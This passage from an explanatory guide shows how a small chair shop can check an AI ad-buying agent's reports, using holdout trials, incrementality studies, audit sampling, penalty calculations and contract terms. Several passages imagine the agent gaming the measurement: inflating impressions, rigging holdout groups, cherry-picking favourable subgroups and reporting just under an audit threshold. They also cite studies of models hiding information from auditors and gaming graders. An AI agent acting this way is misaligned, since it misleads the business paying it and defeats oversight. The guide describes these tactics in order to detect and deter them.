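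The chair shop's owner should ask the verifier for separate totals of delivered, general invalid, sophisticated invalid, measurable and viewable impressions, and ask the buying platform which refunds it has paid. A single figure for "valid impressions" would let the agent choose the definition that makes its results look best.

A detector can disprove a claim more firmly than it can confirm one. If the agent writes that all 9.2 million impressions reached people, a few thousand matches with the list of declared bots are enough to disprove it. But the absence of a flag means only that the detector found nothing wrong with an impression. In the example above, 1.1% of the unflagged impressions were still invalid. If the detector had caught only 23% of the bots, as the IAS publisher tool did with undeclared bots in Adalytics' sample, it would have missed 354,200 impressions, or 3.9% of those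 it left unflagged.

That weaker detector would also have made the campaign look better, because it would have flagged only 2.1% of it, compared with 5.0% for the stronger one. A low rate of invalid traffic can mean a clean campaign or a poor detector, which is another reason for the owner to choose the verifier. The owner can compare verifiers by asking each for its results on visits of known origin, including undeclared bots.

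Detecting fake clicks can also change the number of sales credited to ads. Bots rarely buy chairs, so the orders in the shop's book are real. But a real order can be credited to a fake click, as Uber alleged against the ad networks. Suppose the order book confirms 1,500 credited sales, and the verifier flags the clicks behind 100 of them. Credited sales fall to 1,400 and ROAS falls from 3 to 2.8, although the shop sold the same number of chairs. The other 1,400 buyers may well have seen a valid ad, but detection can't show whether they would have bought the chair without it.

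## Incremental effect: whether the ads caused the sales

The incremental effect of a campaign is the number of sales with the ads minus the number without them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same shopper. If a woman sees an ad for a chair on Monday and buys the chair on Thursday, the records contain the ad and the order, but not what she would have done without the ad.

Attribution does not address this problem, because it credits the sale to the ad simply for coming first. Suppose she had already chosen the chair on Sunday, and the agent showed her the ad because she had visited the product page. The ad would correctly get credit under the rule, even though it did not cause the sale. Attribution can also miss sales that ads did cause, such as when a shopper buys after the window has closed. A report can therefore mislead the owner about whether to advertise again, even when the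 orders are real, the viewers are human and the arithmetic is correct.

### The chair shop's holdout

To estimate what sales would have been without the ads, the owner needs a holdout, a randomly chosen group of people who don't see the ads. Because the choice is random, only chance and the ads can make the two groups' sales differ, and the owner can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

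Suppose the owner randomly splits two million potential customers in half before the campaign. The agent spends the whole $100,000 advertising to the first million and must not advertise to the second million.

| Group | People | Purchases | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for ads | 1,000,000 | 5,500 | 0.55% |
| Held out | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.50% |
| Difference | | 500 | 0.05 points |

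The ads caused about 500 sales, worth $100,000, so the incremental ROAS is 1.0. The agent reported a ROAS of 4 because it credited the ads with 2,000 sales, at least three-quarters of which would have happened anyway.

When purchases are rare, the number in a group varies by chance with a standard deviation of roughly its square root. The standard error of the difference is therefore about √(5,500 + 5,000) ≈ 102 sales. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 500 extra sales, from about 300 to 700, which gives an incremental ROAS between 0.6 and 1.4. The shop keeps $80 per chair before advertising costs, so 500 extra sales earned it $40,000 and the campaign lost $60,000. Even with 700 extra sales, the shop would have lost $44,000. It needed 1,250 to break even.

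The owner should count all purchases in both groups, whether or not attribution credits them to an ad. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that a holdout measures the difference in total sales wherever the customer buys. If the shop also sells through a marketplace, the owner should count those orders too. "Revenue" should mean the price of the chair, excluding the shipping and tax at issue in the Shops ads complaint.

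### Ads for people who are about to buy

A buying agent can produce a ROAS of 4 from ads that lose money just by pursuing the goal it was given, without deceiving anyone. Suppose the shop's agent can choose between two audiences, each with 10,000 people and costing $1,000 to reach, and the attribution rule credits every purchase by someone who saw an ad.

| Audience | Purchases without ads | Purchases with ads | Credited ROAS | Incremental ROAS | Shop's gain |
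|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent visitors to the product page | 200 | 210 | 42 | 2 | −$200 |
| People new to the shop | 10 | 40 | 8 | 6 | $1,400 |

An agent that compares 42 with 8 will move the budget to recent visitors, and the shop will lose money on them. Better predictions of who will buy can make this worse, because the people most likely to buy are often the ones an ad influences least.

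*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) proposed basing bids on how much seeing the ad would change a person's probability of buying. Conventional bids rise with the probability that the person will buy and that the ad will get the credit. In the example, a conventional bidder would offer about five times as much for a recent visitor as for a newcomer (2.1% against 0.4%), while a lift-based bidder would offer three times as much for the newcomer (0.3 percentage points against 0.1).

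*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* compared lift-based bidding with conventional bidding in a blind test with five advertisers. According to a survey of the field, *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), lift-based bidding brought the advertisers more sales, but last-touch attribution gave more of the credit to the conventional bidder. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* also shows that buying platforms may oppose lift-based bidding because it raises their cost per credited sale. An agency whose fee depends on credited sales has the same reason not to change its agent's settings.

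*Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) suggests basing both bids and credit on estimates of each ad's effect from randomised experiments. The owner of a small shop can't build such a system, but can at least avoid paying the operator according to the number of sales credited to the ads.

### eBay's search ads and tests by region

The best-known evidence that ads can fail to cause most of the sales credited to them comes from eBay. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) starts from the premise that people who click on search ads often already intend to buy. When eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines, 99.5% of the clicks it gave up still reached its site through the free results below.

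The researchers then tested ads on other searches, such as searches for a type of product. They turned off eBay's Google ads in about 30% of the 210 US media markets, chosen at random, and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. In a conventional analysis of eBay's spending and sales, the estimated return on these ads was more than 1,600%. In the trial, it was −63%, with a 95% interval from −124% to −3%. The ads did bring in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers who would have bought anyway.

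eBay was already famous, so far more people looked for it by name than would look for a small chair shop. The same ads might do more for the shop. But an agent that buys searches for the shop's own name is likely to report an excellent ROAS on them, and the owner should be suspicious of it.

Tests by region suit an owner who trusts neither the agent nor the seller, because nobody has to track individuals. The owner draws the regions, tells the agent where not to advertise, and counts orders by delivery address. The interval is usually wider than in a test on individuals. Suppose the shop serves 200 regions, each buying about 50 chairs a month without ads, and a region's sales typically differ by 10 chairs from the number predicted from its past sales. If ads run in a random 100 regions and cause 500 sales, the 95% interval is about 220 to 780, compared with 300 to 700 for the test on individuals.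 People who see an ad in one region and order to an address in another make the difference between regions with and without ads even less clear.

### Facebook's trials and ghost ads

Many advertisers use observational methods instead of trials. They compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't, then adjust for differences such as age and past purchases. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) tested such methods against 15 randomised trials that US advertisers ran on Facebook in 2015, each with 2 million to 140 million users. In half the trials, every observational method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. Most of the wrong estimates were too high, though some were much too low.

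The cause is selection. People who use Facebook heavily see more ads and may also shop more online. Facebook's software shows the ad more often to users it expects to buy, and competing advertisers' bids also affect who sees it. An analyst who cannot adjust for all three factors will attribute some of their effects to the ad.

More data did not solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the comparison on 663 trials with more than 5,000 facts about each user, more than most advertisers or measurement firms can get. It tried two methods. Matching compares people with similar predicted chances of seeing the ad. Double machine learning predicts both who will see the ad and who will buy, then looks for a relationship in what the predictions leave unexplained.

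| Outcome | Median lift in randomised trials | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as a page view | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better of the two methods gave a median almost five times too high. The advertisers had chosen to run trials, so they may not be typical, but there is no obvious reason why that would make the observational methods fail. Moakler works for Meta, and a finding that only trials give reliable answers favours companies that can run them. But the trials made Meta's ads look less effective than the observational methods did.

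In these trials, Facebook assigned each user account to a group. When the advertiser won an auction for a user in the control group, Facebook showed that user the next ad in the auction instead. The control group therefore saw the ads it would have seen without the campaign. In older trials, advertisers often had to buy charity ads to fill the space.

The ghost-ad design also records each time a person in the control group would have seen the ad. Suppose the chair ads reached 600,000 of the million eligible people, and those people bought 4,200 chairs, a rate of 0.70%. Comparing that rate with the whole holdout's 0.50% would overstate the ads' effect, at 1,200 sales, because people who spend more time online are more likely both to see ads and to shop. Ghost-ad records identify the 600,000 people in the holdout who would have seen the ads. If they bought 3,700 chairs, the estimated effect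 is again 500 sales. The interval narrows to about 330 to 670, because the comparison excludes people the ads would not have reached, whose purchases only add noise.

Attribution did better in another set of Meta trials than the chair shop's example might suggest. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) uses data from 2,226 trials. Sales credited to a last click within seven days were on average 1.33 times the sales the ads caused, with ratios of 1.2 in e-commerce and 2.0 in travel. Credited sales per dollar also ranked campaigns in much the same order as the trial results, with a correlation of 0.89 between the rankings. Gordon and colleagues warn that clicks may be much poorer evidence in search advertising, where people arrive already intending to buy. An agent that optimises for clicks could also weaken the relationship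 between credited and caused sales, since it would seek out cases where ads get credit for sales they did not cause.

### Tests of Meta's automated campaigns

Advantage+, Meta's automated campaign product, sets budgets, picks audiences and tests ads with little human control. Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025) summarises 640 tests of Meta advertising since the start of 2024, including direct comparisons of Advantage+ with campaigns that people managed. Haus sold these tests to the advertisers.

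By Meta's figures, Advantage+ had a ROAS 2.4% higher than manual campaigns. In the direct comparisons, however, its incremental ROAS on the advertisers' own direct sales was 12% lower on average, and 58% of brands did better with manual campaigns. Advantage+ also spent 18% less per day. Advertisers usually get less from each additional dollar, so the lower spending should have helped Advantage+.

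Haus suggests that Advantage+ may identify likely buyers "a bit too well". Software that optimises for credited sales could be expected to do this, but the tests do not establish the cause. Haus has an interest in showing that platforms' figures need checking, and it published no uncertainty intervals for these averages. Its customers spent an average of $14 million a year on Meta, so a small shop's results could differ. The report also included findings favourable to Meta. It found that Meta's ads raised advertisers' main measure of success by 19% on average, and that seven-day click attribution understated the ads' effect by 15%.

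That last figure seems to contradict the factor of 1.33 in Gordon and colleagues' trials, but the two studies differ in their advertisers, years and attribution rules. Haus also typically kept counting sales for about nine days after the ads stopped, which would capture some late purchases. An owner who applied a correction from one study could therefore adjust the shop's ROAS in the wrong direction.

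Meta has since offered a setting called Incremental Attribution, which aims ads at sales they are likely to cause. Haus's *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) compared the return advertisers earned under this setting and the standard one, again using trials rather than Meta's reports.

| Period | Return relative to the standard setting | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
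| July 2024 – June 2025 | 0.80 | 0.58–1.10 |
| July 2025 – June 2026 | 1.26 | 1.11–1.43 |

The first interval includes 1, so the earlier evidence against the new setting was weak, although Haus calls the change a reversal. The later result is firmer, because a 95% interval would run from about 1.04 to 1.53, which still favours the new setting. Some of the change came from the mix of advertisers, as brands that sell only directly to customers gained most and made up more of the later tests. Even so, this is encouraging evidence that automated buying can improve when its goal is closer to causing sales.

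### How many people a trial needs

Random assignment removes bias but not noise, and sales are often very noisy. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 trials by large US retailers and financial firms that had spent $2.8 million on ads. The median 95% confidence interval for return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser might learn only that its return was between −40% and 60%.

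The 2013 draft of *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* uses a typical retail campaign to show why the effect of ads on sales is hard to detect. The ads cost $0.14 per person and the retailer keeps half of each sale, so a 25% return requires $0.35 of extra sales per person. But people spend $7 on average during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75. With a million people in each of the test and control groups, the standard error is √(2 / 1,000,000) × $75 ≈ $0.106. The $0.35 effect is 3.3 times that, which is large enough to detect. With 100,000 people in each group, the advertiser would fail to detect the effect 74% of the time.

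Only 3 of the 25 trials could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median trial would have needed nine times as many people to do so. The median retail trial would have needed 61 times as many people to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

The same arithmetic makes observational methods look even worse, because a small selection effect can exceed the effect of the ads. In Lewis and Rao's example, an ad costs half a cent and a sale earns $30, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. They write that if targeted people are 10% more likely to buy anyway, the selection effect will be 600 times as large as the ad's effect. That is true only if 10% means ten percentage points. If it means a relative increase, such as from 1% to 1.1%, the selection effect is 6 times as large, which is still enough to ruin the estimate.

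The chair shop gets a narrower interval than most of these retailers because its customers buy little from it besides the occasional chair. The standard deviation of spending per person is about 140 times the ad cost per person, compared with about 540 times for Lewis and Rao's typical retailer. With smaller budgets and purchases in the same proportions, the shop's results would be as follows.

| Budget | People in each group | Purchases | 95% interval for incremental ROAS |
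|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,500 and 5,000 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 550 and 500 | −0.3 to 2.3 |
| $1,000 | 10,000 | 55 and 50 | −3.0 to 5.0 |

The $10,000 trial cannot show whether the ads had any effect, but it can rule out an incremental ROAS of 4 and show that the figure fell short of the 2.5 the shop needs to break even. Refuting an exaggerated claim takes far fewer people than measuring a return precisely. A $1,000 trial cannot refute the claim on its own, but an owner can repeat it and pool the results if the campaigns are similar.

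### Who controls the trial

The owner, or a verifier the owner hires, should control the random assignment, the sales data and the analysis plan. An agent or seller that controls any of these can change the measured effect.

An agent can make ineffective ads look effective by changing which group a few people are in. Suppose the eligible group and the holdout each have a million people, and the ads have no effect, so each group would make 5,000 purchases. If the agent swaps 250 people in the holdout who are about to buy with 250 people in the eligible group who are not, the eligible group makes 5,250 purchases and the holdout makes 4,750. The ads then appear to have caused 500 sales. The owner should draw the groups without the agent's help and check that they bought similar amounts before the campaign.

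The agent has to know which people not to show ads to, so it can still bias the result if it controls other marketing. For example, it could send a discount code only to people in the eligible group. Prices, emails and other campaigns should stay the same for both groups. The verifier can use the ad sellers' delivery logs to check that people in the holdout saw no ads.

The sales data should come from the shop's order records and cover everyone in both groups. If the agent supplies only the purchases it has matched to an ad, the holdout group will appear to have bought almost nothing, and the ads will seem to have caused nearly all the sales.

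The analysis plan should fix the outcome, the dates and the calculation before the trial starts. Otherwise, an agent can search through many results for a favourable one. If the ads have no effect, a 95% interval still has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above zero. An agent that examines 20 independent groups of customers then has a 40% chance of finding at least one such result (1 − 0.975²⁰), and it can report that group's figure accurately even though the ads had no effect.

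A closed platform that sells ads usually controls more of the experiment than the advertiser would like. In the Facebook trials, Facebook assigned users to groups, and its code on the advertisers' websites recorded the purchases. Critics also object that the platform's software may show ads to different kinds of people in different groups, a problem called divergent delivery.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on the type of test. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch and colleagues (2025) examined 3,204 of Meta's Lift tests, which compare people eligible for ads with a group that sees none, and found no meaningful imbalance between the groups. In 181,890 A/B tests, which compare two versions of an ad without a holdout, the audiences clearly differed because Meta's software had sent each version to the people it predicted were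 likely to respond.

An A/B test on Meta can show the chair shop which combination of ad and audience did better, but not whether one ad's wording was more persuasive or whether either ad caused any sales. Careful design reduces the imbalance between the ads' audiences. In a field study of social media comments, *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) gave each version the same budget, launched them all at once, aimed for one impression per user, and spent enough over several weeks to reach nearly everyone in the chosen area.

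Burtch and colleagues' finding is good evidence that Meta's Lift groups are comparable, but it doesn't confirm the purchases Meta records for them. Unless law or contract gives a verifier access to the platform's data, the owner's best check is to run a regional test on the same campaign and count the orders independently. If the intervals from the two tests are far apart, the owner has a specific discrepancy to raise with the platform.

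### Cost and delay

A holdout costs the shop only the profit the ads would have made from the people held out. The shop gives up some sales, which is the usual objection, but it also saves the money it would have spent on those ads. In the chair shop's example, the ads lost money, and showing them to the second million people as well would have doubled the loss.

If the ads had instead caused 1,500 sales, the shop would have gained $20,000 on the million people eligible for them (1,500 × $80 − $100,000). Holding out another million would then have cost it another $20,000 in missed gains, assuming it had the money to reach them. Holding out only 200,000 of the two million would cut that cost to $4,000 but make the interval about 1.7 times as wide. The trial may be free, as *Close Enough?* notes that several leading platforms offer advertisers free testing tools, but an owner who wants an independent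 verifier will have to pay for one.

Between trials, an owner can use the last result to adjust attribution. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) describes a large advertising system that uses attribution day to day and corrects it with occasional experiments. The chair shop's order book confirmed 1,500 credited sales under the agreed rule, and the holdout showed that the ads caused 500, so the owner could divide future credited sales by three. But if the agent still pursues credited sales, it may show more ads to people who were already about to buy, and dividing by three would then overstate the sales the ads caused.

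Gordon and colleagues developed a more elaborate version called PIE. It uses past trials to learn how a campaign's features, including its credited sales, relate to its incremental effect, then predicts the effect of campaigns that had no trial. Its predictions explained 88% of the variation in incremental sales per dollar, compared with 19% for last-click figures. The share fell to 72% for advertisers outside its training data, and by about 21 percentage points for a year outside that data. When trained on only 50 trials, PIE explained 37%.

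A small advertiser will never have enough trials of its own to make such a prediction, so it would have to get one from a platform that does. Amazon already uses a version of PIE, and Meta uses similar methods. Two of PIE's three developers also hold positions at Amazon, and the third works at Meta. The method may be sound, but an advertiser that relies on such a prediction is again accepting the seller's estimate of how well the ads it sold worked.

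Trials are also slow for an agent that moves money every day. Haus found that 96% of its tests of whole Meta accounts had detected an effect by the halfway point, so a large advertiser may need only a week or two to learn that its ads have an effect. Comparing two ways of buying ads can take longer. Advantage+ was 9% ahead of manual campaigns halfway through the tests, level when the ads stopped, and 12% behind once Haus had counted the later sales. An agent that checked at the halfway point would have moved the budget to Advantage+, which turned out worse. People may take weeks to choose a $200 chair, so the shop's owner should keep counting purchases in both groups for some time after the ads end, and decide before the trial begins when to stop counting.

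## How often to audit and what a false report should cost

Suppose a verifier charges $4,000 to reconcile one of the chair shop's $100,000 campaigns with other parties' records. Checking every campaign would add 4% to the cost of advertising, and checking one in twenty would add 0.2%. Rare checks can still deter false reports if the author of a false report loses enough when a check exposes it.

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of his 1968 essay, Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from their alternatives. The number of offences then depends on both the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Catching offenders takes police and courts, while raising a fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders care only about the average outcome, society therefore saves most by catching very few of them and fining those few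 heavily.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) applies similar reasoning to a contract in which only one party knows how much an investment earned and an audit is costly. Under the best fixed rule, a borrower who reports enough profit pays a set amount without an audit, and one who reports less is always audited. Townsend also gives an example in which both parties can do better if only some low reports are audited, because the threat of an audit is enough to keep the borrower honest. Unlike a borrower, a buying agent's operator gains by overstating results, so an advertiser has most reason to audit reports of good results.

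### When a false report does not pay

Let *g* be the operator's gain from a false report, *a* the probability of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects the falsehood, and *F* the penalty. The operator expects to lose *a* × *d* × *F*, so the false report does not pay when

*g* < *a* × *d* × *F*, or equivalently *F* > *g* / (*a* × *d*).

Suppose the operator bills the shop for every impression its agent reports, including the 800,000 that had no match in the logs. At a $10 CPM, those impressions add $8,000 to the bill. If an audit has an 80% chance of detecting the overstatement, the required penalty is as follows.

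| Share of campaigns audited | Average audit cost per campaign | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 | $200,000 |
| 20% | $800 | $50,000 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 100% | $4,000 | $10,000 |

These penalties include repayment of the $8,000. If the contract requires repayment separately, the extra penalty is $192,000 at a 5% audit rate and $12,000 at 50%. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for AI agents that includes the cost of preparing a false report, which is probably small for software.

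Some real penalties are large multiples of the gain. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give the example of China's export controls, which carry fines of five to ten times the illicit turnover. On $8,000, the fine would be $40,000 to $80,000. The lower fine would deter the operator if the shop audited 25% of campaigns, and the higher fine would do so at 12.5%. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid amount plus a fee of up to $100. On $8,000, that would be at most $8,100, which would not deter the operator even if the shop audited every campaign, because 80% of $8,100 is $6,480, less than the $8,000 gain.

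The operator's gain can differ greatly from the shop's loss. An agency that earns a 10% commission makes only $800 from $8,000 of false impressions, but the inflated report may also help it keep the client. If the report raises the chance of keeping an account worth $60,000 in future profit by 20 percentage points, that alone is worth $12,000. At a 5% audit rate, the penalty would then have to exceed $300,000.

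The chance of detection also varies from claim to claim. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows that the necessary penalty grows without limit as detection becomes rarer, so below some detection rate no affordable penalty works. If the operator claims that its ads caused 2,000 sales and the shop has no holdout, an audit has almost no chance of disproving the claim. The shop would do better to pay for a trial than to increase the fine in the contract.

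If the contract penalises only deliberate falsehoods, the shop must also prove that the operator knew the truth. If it can do so in only a quarter of the cases an audit finds, the effective chance of detection falls from 80% to 20%, and the penalty required at a 5% audit rate rises to $800,000. Penalising any material overstatement, whatever its cause, avoids this problem. This is harsh on honest mistakes, but it gives the operator a reason to look for its own errors.

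Audits can also accuse an operator whose report is correct. The audit rate times the penalty is $10,000 in every row of the table, so if 5% of audits of honest operators end in a false accusation, an honest operator expects to lose $500 per campaign, which it would probably add to its price. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to limit false accusations in a similar situation, where AI companies charge by the token (a short piece of text) and count the tokens themselves. The audit collects evidence until a running score exceeds 20, which limits the chance of flagging an honest provider to 5%. In simulations, honest providers almost never reached that score.

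Large penalties have practical limits. If an agency can pay at most $50,000 before going bankrupt, a $200,000 penalty deters it no more than a $50,000 one, so the shop would have to audit at least 20% of campaigns. Courts in the US and some other countries may also refuse to enforce a contractual sum far out of proportion to any plausible loss. These limits are a reason to audit more often than in Becker's simplest case, where the best policy is to audit very rarely.

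The owner should also commit to an audit rate in advance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that answers questions and another that decides whether to audit the answers. A higher penalty for bad answers leaves fewer of them to find, so the auditor has less reason to check. At the point where neither system gains by changing its behaviour, doubling the gap between reward and punishment halves the audit rate but leaves the share of good answers unchanged. The same could happen to an owner who decides each month whether an audit seems worthwhile. Fixing the rate in the contract keeps audits going after several clean reports.

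### How many records to check

An audit does not need to examine all 10 million impressions. If a share *q* of the records is false and the verifier draws *n* at random, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, this has to be no more than 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*).

| Share of records that are false | Records needed | Records needed if the check misses one false record in five |
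|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 8% | 36 | 46 |

The last row fits the chair shop's campaign, where 800,000 of 10 million impressions had no match. The number of records needed barely depends on the size of the campaign, so 299 are enough for a 1% share whether the shop bought 100,000 impressions or a billion. Process Excellence Network's shortcut for 95% confidence is to divide 3 by the share, which gives 300 for 1%, one more than the exact answer.

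The inspector general of the US housing department tells auditors to use the same method when testing compliance (HUD OIG, 2011). They choose a confidence level of 90%, 95% or 99%, tolerate an exception rate of 5–10%, and expect no exceptions in the sample. At 90% confidence, the formula gives a sample of 45 records for a 5% rate and 22 for a 10% rate.

The chance of detection in the deterrence condition depends on the sample size. If 8% of records are false and the check recognises every false one, a sample of 20 records has an 81% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 36 has a 95% chance. At a 5% audit rate, the larger sample would lower the necessary penalty from about $200,000 to about $168,000. Doubling the audit rate would halve the penalty, so once the sample is reasonably large, the shop gains more by auditing more campaigns than by checking more records in each.

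A single false record shows that the report contains an error, but not how many records are false. If the verifier checks 1,000 records and finds 80 false, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false records in the whole campaign is about 6.3% to 9.7%, or 630,000 to 970,000 of its 10 million impressions. Even if a sample of 299 records contains no false ones, the owner can only be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all records are false, which could still be nearly 100,000 impressions.

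### Samples the agent cannot foresee

All these figures assume that the verifier draws records at random from a complete list and that the agent cannot predict which ones. If the verifier always checks the first Monday of the month, an agent can report that day accurately and invent impressions on other days. One safeguard is to make the agent submit its final report before the verifier draws the sample. The verifier also has to draw individual records from the whole campaign, because checking 300 records from one honest site would not detect false records from the others.

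The same applies to choosing which campaigns to audit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by suspicious activity, so that agents do not learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of audits can reward a misleading report. The researchers asked AI models how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. A verifier could check a model's report by changing one part and seeing whether the answer changed, but it could test only some of the parts.

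If an auditor tests only the parts a model says were most important, the model can avoid every test by saying nothing was important. An honest claim of importance exposes the model to a loss because each test is slightly noisy. When Zhang and colleagues spelled out the payoffs, five commercial models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully, depending on the audit rule. Choosing a small share of the tests independently of the report removes the advantage of hiding everything.

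It is better for the chair shop's owner to audit a random share of all campaigns, and to add more audits gradually as the claimed amount rises, than to audit only reports that meet a condition the agent can avoid. If the owner audits only the weeks that the agent marks as doubtful, the agent's best strategy is to mark none. If the owner audits only campaigns with a reported ROAS of at least 4, the agent's best strategy may be to report 3.9. With a $50,000 penalty and 80% detection, for example, a 5% random audit rate deters a false claim worth less than $2,000, and a 20% rate deters one worth less than $8,000.

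### What a penalty means for software

The operator pays any fine, since the agent has no money. The agent's behavior depends on how its developer trained the model, its instructions and what its operator scores it on. Many agencies use a model that another company trained, so fining the agency does not change the model. The fine can still lead the agency to switch models, rewrite the instructions or use ordinary software instead of the agent to copy the figures.

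Telling the agent about audits may also help. The models in Zhang and colleagues' test followed explicitly stated incentives, and Xu and colleagues found more deception when instructions mentioned that checking was weak. But a sentence about a $200,000 fine is only an instruction to the model, and the agent doesn't pay the fine if it ignores it.

A penalty can affect a model more directly during training, when a low score makes similar behaviour less likely. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models with an automatic grader that often rewarded poor answers. They audited some answers, replacing the grader's score with one from a more reliable grader and subtracting a penalty if the first score was much too high. They varied the audit rate but kept the rate times the penalty constant, so a model that responded only to the average penalty would have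 behaved the same way at every rate.

| Answers audited | Size of fine | How often AI judges preferred the trained model to its starting version |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare, enormous ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how models learn, because the rare fines let a few examples dominate each update. They also tried auditing answers that looked suspicious. This worked about as well per audit as random checks, but the model's changing behaviour pushed the audit rate from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, though the difference from random audits could have been chance.

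These models had only 1–2 billion parameters, and the experiment measured answer quality rather than the honesty of reports. Still, a large but rare penalty that would deter an agency may teach a model very little. A developer training a buying agent should check its practice reports often and score them against order books and logs rather than the agent's own claims.

A penalty achieves least when it falls on a party that cannot change the software. Meta's terms make advertisers solely responsible for edits its AI makes to their ads from October 30, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*). Agencies told Rijo that Advantage+ was adding translations and AI images to ads without their consent. Those terms cover the content of ads, but a similar clause for reports would make the chair shop pay for the mistakes of a model that only the platform can correct.

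### Paying for reported results, verified results or a fixed fee

The shop can also reduce the gain from a false report by changing how it pays. Suppose it pays the sellers directly and pays the operator a separate fee. As before, the agent reports 2,000 credited sales, the order book confirms 1,500, and a holdout shows that the ads caused about 500.

| Basis of the fee | Fee | Gain from reporting 2,000 instead of 1,500 | Main weakness |
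|---|---|---|---|
| $5 per sale the agent reports | $10,000 | $2,500 | Rewards a false report |
| $5 per credited sale in the order book | $7,500 | None | Rewards ads to people already about to buy |
| $15 per sale the ads caused | $7,500 | None | Fee depends partly on chance |
| Fixed fee | $7,500 | None this month | Little reward for better work |

Paying the operator for sales the ads caused rewards what the shop wants, but the estimate of those sales is noisy. The 95% interval of 300 to 700 sales means the fee could be anywhere from $4,500 to $10,500. A small operator may refuse that risk or charge extra for it. The operator would also have a strong reason to interfere with the holdout.

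A fixed fee follows Townsend's reasoning that a payment needs no audit if it does not depend on what only one party knows. It removes the operator's gain this month from a false report, but the operator could still gain later because the shop may decide whether to renew the contract based on the report.

A mix of fixed and per-sale pay seems best for the chair shop. With a fixed fee of $6,000 plus $3 for each sale the ads caused, the operator would receive $7,500 for 500 sales, and between $6,900 and $8,100 over the whole interval. It would still earn more for doing better, but a lucky month would not change its income much.

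### Terms to put in the contract

Advertisers usually set such terms in a master services agreement, the umbrella contract with an agency or vendor. These contracts often have gaps. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining master services agreement*, reports that only 61% of marketers' contracts cover principal media, the resale of ad space to clients that K2 found at some agencies. For a buying agent, the contract should cover at least four things:

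- Audit rights: the shop may choose a verifier, which gets the records directly from the operator and its suppliers. The contract states how long they must keep the records and who pays for the audit.
- Withheld payment: the shop keeps back part of the bill until an audit ends or a fixed period passes without one.
- Repayment: the operator returns any money it received for results that the records do not support, whether or not it made an honest mistake.
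- Disclosure of errors: the operator tells the shop within, say, ten days of finding an error and corrects earlier reports that contain it.

Withholding payment saves the shop from collecting a penalty in court. Suppose the shop withholds $10,000 of the $100,000 from the operator in the earlier example that bills for reported impressions. If an audit exposes a false report, the operator loses the $10,000 and repays the $8,000. This $18,000 loss deters the false report only if the shop audits at least 56% of campaigns. If the operator would also lose an account worth $60,000 in future profit, auditing 13% is enough. Much of the deterrence therefore comes from the threat of leaving, which a shop that depends on one platform for its customers cannot make credibly.

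The duty to disclose errors works better if operators that come forward face a lower penalty. An operator that pays the full penalty for any error has little reason to search for old ones. The contract could require repayment but no further penalty if the operator reports a mistake before it learns of an audit. An operator that discovers a faulty formula would then lose less by admitting it than by continuing to publish its results.

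### Spending caps and human approval

A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend, and human approval lets a person stop a purchase, but neither shows that a report is true. An agent with a cap of $5,000 a day can still report 500,000 impressions when sellers delivered 460,000.

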